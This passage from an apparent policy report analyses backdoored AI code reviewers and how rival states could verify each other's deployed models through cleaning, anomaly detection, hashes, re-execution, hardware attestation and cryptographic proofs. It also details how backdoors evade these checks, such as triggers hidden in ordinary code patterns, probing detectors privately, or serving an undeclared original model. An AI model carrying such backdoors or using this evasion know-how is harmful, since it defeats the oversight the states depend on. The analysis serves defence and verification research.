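For example, suppose each rewriting destroys the trigger 30% of the time, and the model finds the flaw in 80% of the versions without a trigger. Each version then has a 24% chance of exposing the flaw. If the versions are independent, at least one of the ten exposes it 94% of the time, while a majority expose it less than 2% of the time. Pooling the versions also increases false alarms. If the model reports an imaginary flaw in 5% of clean versions, pooling ten independent versions produces a false alarm for 40% of clean changes.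 The agency can reduce false alarms by asking the model for an input that demonstrates each flaw.

| Defense | Cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Limited role | About $210,000 a year for the server | Flaws that reviewers miss because they trust the model |
| Planted flaws before adoption | About $3 of queries per description at interface prices, plus staff time | Triggers that nobody thought to test |
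| Ten rewritten versions | Ten times the computation, and more false findings | Triggers in what the code does |
| Activation alarm | About 100 full human reviews a month | Triggers that work through ordinary components |
| Planted flaws after adoption | Staff time | Rare combinations of flaw and trigger |

Fine-tuning is not on this list because it takes more hardware and its results are less certain. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 12 terabytes for this model, which would take at least 86 H200 processors. Training a small add-on needs much less memory, but the experiments on fine-tuning give no reliable way to predict whether either method would remove an unknown backdoor. Retraining is more promising against a known problem. Hirundo's modified Qwen3-Coder no longer showed the three gaps the company had targeted, although anoni.net notes that in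 another comparison, code for the US contractor still did significantly worse than code for a neutral customer.

Functional attribution is also impractical at this size. Storing 1,000 altered copies of the model would take about 750 terabytes.

The agency should also avoid using models from the same maker both to write code and to review it, because the maker could train one model to insert a flaw together with a trigger, and the other to overlook it.

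### When the trigger looks like ordinary code

The hardest backdoor to stop is one triggered by a normal programming habit, such as a particular way of handling errors next to a particular kind of loop. When the agency rewrites the code, it removes a trigger like a string of odd characters in a comment, but a faithful rewrite keeps the error-handling pattern because that is part of what the program does. If the maker has trained the model to overlook one type of mistake in one setting, the mistake itself can be part of the trigger. The agency would have to fix the mistake to remove that trigger, which it can't do until someone has found it.

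Other defenses have trouble with this trigger too. The pattern occurs in legitimate code, so the trusted set will contain it and the model's activations may look normal. Distillation may copy the blind spot into the student, as it did with triggers made of common words. Self-correction doesn't help, because checking unrelated functions for flaws doesn't show whether this one has a flaw.

The model's behavior also provides little evidence of a backdoor. A triggered code reviewer fails to mention a flaw, which is harder to notice than the wrong label a triggered image classifier gives. All reviewers overlook some flaws, so if this one normally misses 20%, an investigator who later finds a missed flaw has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

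Staff can expose the simplest backdoors of this type by planting flaws and checking whether the model finds them. With 200 kinds of flaw and 500 common patterns, there are 100,000 pairs, and having the model review one example of each costs about $1,000 at interface prices. Staff can then retest the pairs it misses to separate chance errors from consistent ones. But if the backdoor requires two patterns together, there are about 25 million combinations, and one pass costs about $260,000. A third pattern raises the cost to about $43 million, while the attacker only has to write a few more lines of ordinary code.

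If the agency discovers an attack, investigators may be able to learn the trigger from labeled examples, as in Kaneko's experiments, and search old submissions for it. But Kaneko's guarantee doesn't hold if the model's maker controlled the entire training process.

### Doing without the rival's model

Booz Allen recommends that the United States block Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure by default. The company sells the testing that would decide which models count as trustworthy, but its argument is strong when good substitutes exist. There may be no good open-weight substitute, since the House committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want. An agency that can use closed American models would lose no capability, though it might pay more and would have to send its code to a supplier.

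Switching later could be expensive. The House committees say that replacing a model can take months, and they compare the risk to the $5 billion program to remove Chinese equipment from US telephone networks. A country without strong developers has a harder choice, because every capable model it could use comes from abroad.

As a compromise, a state can use a rival's model only for answers it can check without relying on the model. A mathematical proof qualifies if a trusted proof checker can verify it. So does a report of a software flaw that includes an input that makes the program fail, since the state can run the program on that input to confirm the failure.

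New code usually doesn't qualify. In one of CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 built a working web application with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but left all of it open to anyone. The application would have passed a test of whether its features worked.

A code review qualifies only in part, because the agency can check the flaws that the model reports but not its conclusion that there are no others. The agency can therefore use the rival's model to find reasons to reject a change, but should never treat a lack of reported flaws as a reason to approve one.

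## A state that inspects a model its rival runs

Suppose two rival states agree that every widely deployed AI model must refuse to help anyone attack an electricity grid. Each state declares the models it runs, and inspectors from the other state may test them. One state's model refuses in every test, but it has a backdoor that makes it plan an attack when a prompt contains the trigger.

When a state inspects a model that its rival runs, the danger is that the rival's cyber unit will type the trigger into the rival's own computers, whereas an agency that uses a rival's model worries about triggers that reach it from outside. The inspecting state sees neither the prompt nor the answer unless the agreement gives it access. The rival also decides whether any defense stays switched on.

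The rival has reason to plant a backdoor only if the agreement already controls which model it runs. Otherwise, it can show inspectors a compliant model and run a different one. Backdoors therefore become a bigger concern as the rest of the inspection system improves.

Several defenses also become weaker when the rival runs the model. Smoothing fails against large triggers, and a rival that writes its own prompts can make the trigger as large as it likes because no outsider would notice. The relearning theorem of Christiano and colleagues no longer applies, because the rival picks the trigger. Self-correction could still work in principle, but not yet for language models.

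### The cleaned copy and the deployed model

Suppose the rival gives inspectors a copy of the model's weights. The inspectors prune the copy, fine-tune it on clean data and ask it 10,000 questions about attacking power grids, and it refuses every time. The refusals are evidence about the cleaned copy, but the rival still runs the original. Even if the original has a backdoor, it would probably have refused the same questions, because none of them contains the trigger.

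Inspectors could learn more by running each real prompt through both the original model and the cleaned version and looking for large differences between the answers. A difference might mean that the prompt contains a trigger that works only on the original, or just that the cleaning damaged a skill. But a copy of the weights doesn't include the prompts, so the agreement would also have to grant access to live traffic.

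Cleaning protects the verifying state only if the rival must deploy the cleaned version and inspectors can check that it does. Checking is easiest after pruning, fine-tuning or distillation, because each produces a new set of weights that stays fixed. Inspectors must also check anything else that shapes the model's answers, because the rival could load a small LoRA add-on that restores the old behavior or put instructions in a hidden prompt. Every update to the model would need new cleaning and approval.

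Smoothing and self-correction run separately on each query, so inspectors would have to check the whole procedure for every query, including the random numbers. If the rival picks the noise for smoothing, it can pick noise that leaves its trigger working.

### Run-time detection on live traffic

To be of much use, an anomaly detector has to examine the rival's live traffic, because the inspectors' own test prompts don't contain the trigger. Its flags also have to reach the verifying state, because the rival's staff can ignore flags that only they receive.

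Nearly all the flags would be false alarms about ordinary conversations. Sending those conversations to the inspecting state would expose the rival's users, possibly including its officials. The rival could instead send them to a jointly run facility, where a program both states have agreed on examines them and releases only the number of suspected violations.

The rival has the weights, so if it also has the detector, it can try triggers in private until it finds one that raises no flag. The verifying state could keep the trusted set and the threshold secret, but the rival would then have to let a program it can't fully read examine its traffic. Blocking flagged answers would also show the rival which triggers to avoid, while reporting them silently would not.

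### Proving which model answered

**Hashes.** A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 753 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 would take less than 13 minutes.

The match has to be exact. If inspectors accepted copies with a little random noise in the weights, perhaps to allow for conversion between number formats, the theorem of Choudhary and colleagues implies that they could not efficiently reject a copy with the Sparse Backdoor.

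A hash identifies a file but not what the processors are running. The rival could keep the approved file on a disk and load another, so inspectors need a way to check that the model's answers come from the approved file.

**Re-running a sample.** Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose repeating random parts of a declared computation on chips that the verifying state trusts. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a neutral data center that both states build, maintain and secure. The two ideas fit together as follows:

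1. The rival records every prompt, random seed and answer, and gives inspectors a hash of the day's records, which it then can't alter unnoticed.
2. The two sides draw a random sample of the records.
3. The rival sends the sampled records and the approved weights to the neutral data center.
4. The center checks the hashes, runs the model on the sampled prompts and compares the answers.

A model run honestly can give different answers to the same input. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on how many queries a processor handles at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies this as the most common source of numerical noise. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then change too. When *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) compared 20 repeated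 runs with earlier runs of the same model on the same input, four gave different tokens.

One solution is to measure how large the differences are. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a trusted copy of the model the same random seed and measures how far the provider's tokens depart from the copy's predictions. From 300 tokens of output, this method could detect that a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits, with an AUROC above 0.999. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a stricter solution, which is to control the hardware and software so that honest runs match to the last bit.

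Choosing chips for the neutral center is also difficult, because chips of the rival's type may have hidden functions. Baker and colleagues suggest having the rival convert its code to run on the verifying state's hardware. One expert they interviewed said that simulating the rival's chips in software would cost about 10,000 times as much as using them.

Re-running a triggered prompt reproduces the triggered answer, because the backdoor is part of the approved model. Re-running queries can therefore confirm that the rival used that model, but not that the model is harmless. It also lets an agreed program examine some real answers. If the rival uses its trigger once in a million queries, and the center re-runs 1% of the million queries made each day, a triggered query will enter the sample about once every 100 days.

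**Hardware attestation.** A chip can hold a private key and sign a certificate stating which weights it used on which input, so nobody has to repeat the computation. Attestation relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. It can also use confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and that the UK AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

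The certificate is only as reliable as the chip. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. A rival state would be a stronger attacker than most, because it has physical possession of the chips and one of its own companies may have made them. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion by Baker and colleagues' figures.

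Separate monitoring devices could avoid some of these problems because they can be simpler than AI chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the most thorough kind, which would record all data passing between chips and require manufacturers to redesign the equipment next to the chips.

**Cryptographic proofs.** A proof of inference lets someone check that a particular model produced an answer without repeating the computation or trusting a chip. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve, in November and named checks on the pace of AI development as a possible use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another system and compares it with FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next*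 (Song, 2026) proposes checking only random parts of the computation, as does *Seal, Then Sample*.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Reported cost | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | One token by default | 71–93 times the normal time to read the same text | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | The whole reply | 41–50 times the normal computing time | No |
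| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts of the computation | 13.9 hours for one run | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | Random parts of the computation | 450 seconds | Meant to be; part of the argument is unfinished |

Proving only a sample of requests would make the cost manageable. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving a million such requests a day would cost $64,000 a day, and proving 1% of them would cost $640. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100, so proving 1% of a million 1,024-token requests would take one H100 slightly more than a day.

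Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for Sable. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights, which would take two days at 10,000 proofs a day. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve and Sable also require the rival to change the model it serves. Both prove the answers of a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results vary from run to run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. An honest provider that keeps serving the original may therefore be unable to prove its answers.

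Song's system works with ordinary arithmetic but tolerates errors. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens and still pass. If both limits are lowered to 10%, each proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output from what it is meant to catch, but a hostile state may need to change only a few words.

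None of these proofs would remove a backdoor. A rival can prove that the approved model gave a triggered answer, just as it can for any other answer. In principle, the two states could require the rival to prove that it ran a smoothing procedure or an anomaly detector along with the approved weights. The work of proving would grow with the extra computation, and none of the four systems has been tested this way.

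### Verified training with shared randomness

The verifying state could check how the rival trains the model instead of inspecting the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran an agreed algorithm correctly. The proof also has to cover the random numbers used in training, and they give three options for this: the verifier supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

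Two states that distrust each other could generate a random number as follows:

1. The rival picks a secret number a between 0 and 99 and sends a commitment to it. The commitment is like a sealed envelope, because it hides the number but prevents the rival from changing it.
2. The verifying state picks its own number b and announces it.
3. The rival reveals a, and the verifying state checks it against the commitment.
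4. Both add the numbers and keep the last two digits.

With a = 70 and b = 45, the result is 15. The rival has to fix a before it sees b, and the verifying state has to pick b without knowing a, so the result is random as long as either state picks at random. In practice, the numbers would be far longer and would serve as the seed for all the randomness in training. The agreement would also have to treat it as a violation if the rival refused to reveal a, because otherwise the rival could restart the procedure whenever it disliked the result.

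Goldwasser and colleagues point out two limits of verified training. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. More seriously, the approach covers only a trainer that supplies nothing but computing power. A state that develops its own model also chooses the data, the design and the training code. If it poisons the data, the proof shows only that it trained on the poisoned data as declared.

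Even so, if the two states agreed on the code and shared the randomness, the rival could plant a backdoor only by poisoning the data. Kaneko's theorem covers this kind of attack, but inspectors would still have to find labeled examples of triggered inputs.

Proofs of training are less mature than proofs of inference. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a proof for a 512-token test took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the slower speed, proving a training run of 15 trillion tokens in 512-token pieces would take about 120,000 years of machine time, so the verifying state could check only samples.

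The inspecting state could also re-run random segments of the training, but rounding differences add up, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that they can lead to different final weights. Inspectors would have to tolerate some differences, and a dishonest trainer might use that tolerance to steer the weights. Shared randomness also has to be set up before training begins, so it can't help with models that already exist.

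### What the rival would object to

**The rival's model weights and user data are secret.** An inspector who copied the weights could give them to a competing company, or use them to find inputs that make the model fail and attack the rival's systems with those inputs. Re-running the model to check its answers would also expose users' original prompts to the inspector. Zero-knowledge proofs don't fully solve this problem. In Song's system, for example, the weights stay hidden, but the verifier still sees the user's request and the reply.

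The usual safeguard is a facility that lets large amounts of data in and very little out. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifying state supply and secure the computers, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the building. If each test releases only a pass or a fail, a million tests release at most 125 kilobytes, about one six-millionth of the size of GLM-5.3's weights. The inspectors could still choose tests that reveal something valuable, such as a detail of the model's design. The inspected state would therefore want to review the test programs, but the verifying state would want to keep some test questions secret.

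Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to check that a secret test does what its owner claims and nothing else. They acknowledge that such checks may never be perfect.

**The fix could make the model worse.** A state may refuse to lose even a little accuracy if its rival's models are only a few months ahead or behind. The loss depends heavily on the method. Fine-pruning barely reduced accuracy on clean inputs in tests by Liu and colleagues, but heavy smoothing can reduce it a lot. Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The states could agree on a maximum loss beforehand and apply the same fix to both sides' models, so that neither gained an advantage.

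**The inspectors could plant a backdoor of their own.** If they retrain the rival's model, the same theorems apply to the rival as to the bank, and it may be unable to detect what they added. The rival would have particular reason to reject the vaccination that Bouger and colleagues propose, because it begins by planting a backdoor.

The two states could address this by specifying the retraining together:

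1. They agree on the code, the number of training steps and a large pool of public data.
2. They generate a shared random seed, which determines the training examples and their order.
3. The rival runs the procedure and hashes the resulting weights.
4. The neutral data center runs the same procedure and compares its hash with the rival's.

The last step works only if both computers produce exactly the same bits, which EigenAI aims to achieve for inference. Either state could also have poisoned the public data beforehand, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that screening the data does not reliably protect against this.

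The retraining procedure reassures the rival, but a rival that knows exactly how it works can test backdoors on its own copies of the model until one survives. Drawing the seed only after the rival has committed to its weights prevents it from tailoring the backdoor to particular examples. This does not stop a backdoor that survives almost any fine-tuning, such as one in Goldwasser and colleagues' majority-vote network. The inspectors would have to look for that kind of structure separately.

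### How much access is realistic

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to inspections of each other's models. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September statements, which announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages contain nothing about access to models or data centers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

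The technical proposals are also at an early stage. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computations in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought states could already verify some agreements to share knowledge about AI risks. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both built-in chip features and separate monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. They think whistleblower programs and staff interviews would take the least preparation, though it is unclear how reliable they would be.

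| Access | What the verifying state could do | Prospects as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test ordinary behavior | Available now, but the rival may recognize the tests |
| Published weights | Test, clean and study a copy | Available now for open-weight models |
| Closed weights in a joint facility | The same, with only short results released | Small pilots of related technology; no agreement |
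| Samples of live traffic | Check which model answered and look for anomalies | Research prototypes; no agreement |
| Control over which version the rival deploys | Make a fix binding | Probably years away |

China's leading companies publish the weights of many of their models, so American inspectors can already study those models without permission. The strongest American models are closed. An agreement based on equal access would therefore require the United States to reveal more than it does today, while China might have to reveal little beyond what it already publishes.

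Open-weight models would be good for testing a binding fix, because their weights are already public. Two states could clean such a model by an agreed procedure, deploy it for a harmless service, and use a system like Sable to check that the service runs the cleaned version. The trial would reveal practical problems before either state had to expose anything valuable. By itself it would give little protection, since neither state would run its most sensitive work on that service.

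Some governments may decide they don't need such an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through export controls on chips and strong security for model weights. The narrow gap between Chinese and American models in late 2026 makes that strategy harder to rely on.

### A second, undeclared model

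Every check described above covers only a model that the rival has declared. Song points out that cryptographic proofs show that a provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which processors ran what. The rival can therefore produce valid proofs for the approved model while running another model on other machines.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. Inspectors could compare a data center's power use with what its declared work should require, or track AI chips from the factory to their destruction. They could also rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find hidden sites. A rival trying to evade the agreement would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so strong proofs about the declared model are of limited value if the search for undeclared models is weak.

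These methods are designed for computing that uses thousands of chips over several months. Training a leading model takes that much computing, but running one takes far less. GLM-5.3 fits on a single server with eight processors, and the power that server draws could fall within the measurement error of a large data center's power meters. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chips, or devices that record the data passing between them, might eventually be precise enough to detect use on this scale. Until then, a rival could deploy the cleaned model to the public, prove that the cleaned model answered every query, and keep the original on a server elsewhere for its cyber unit.
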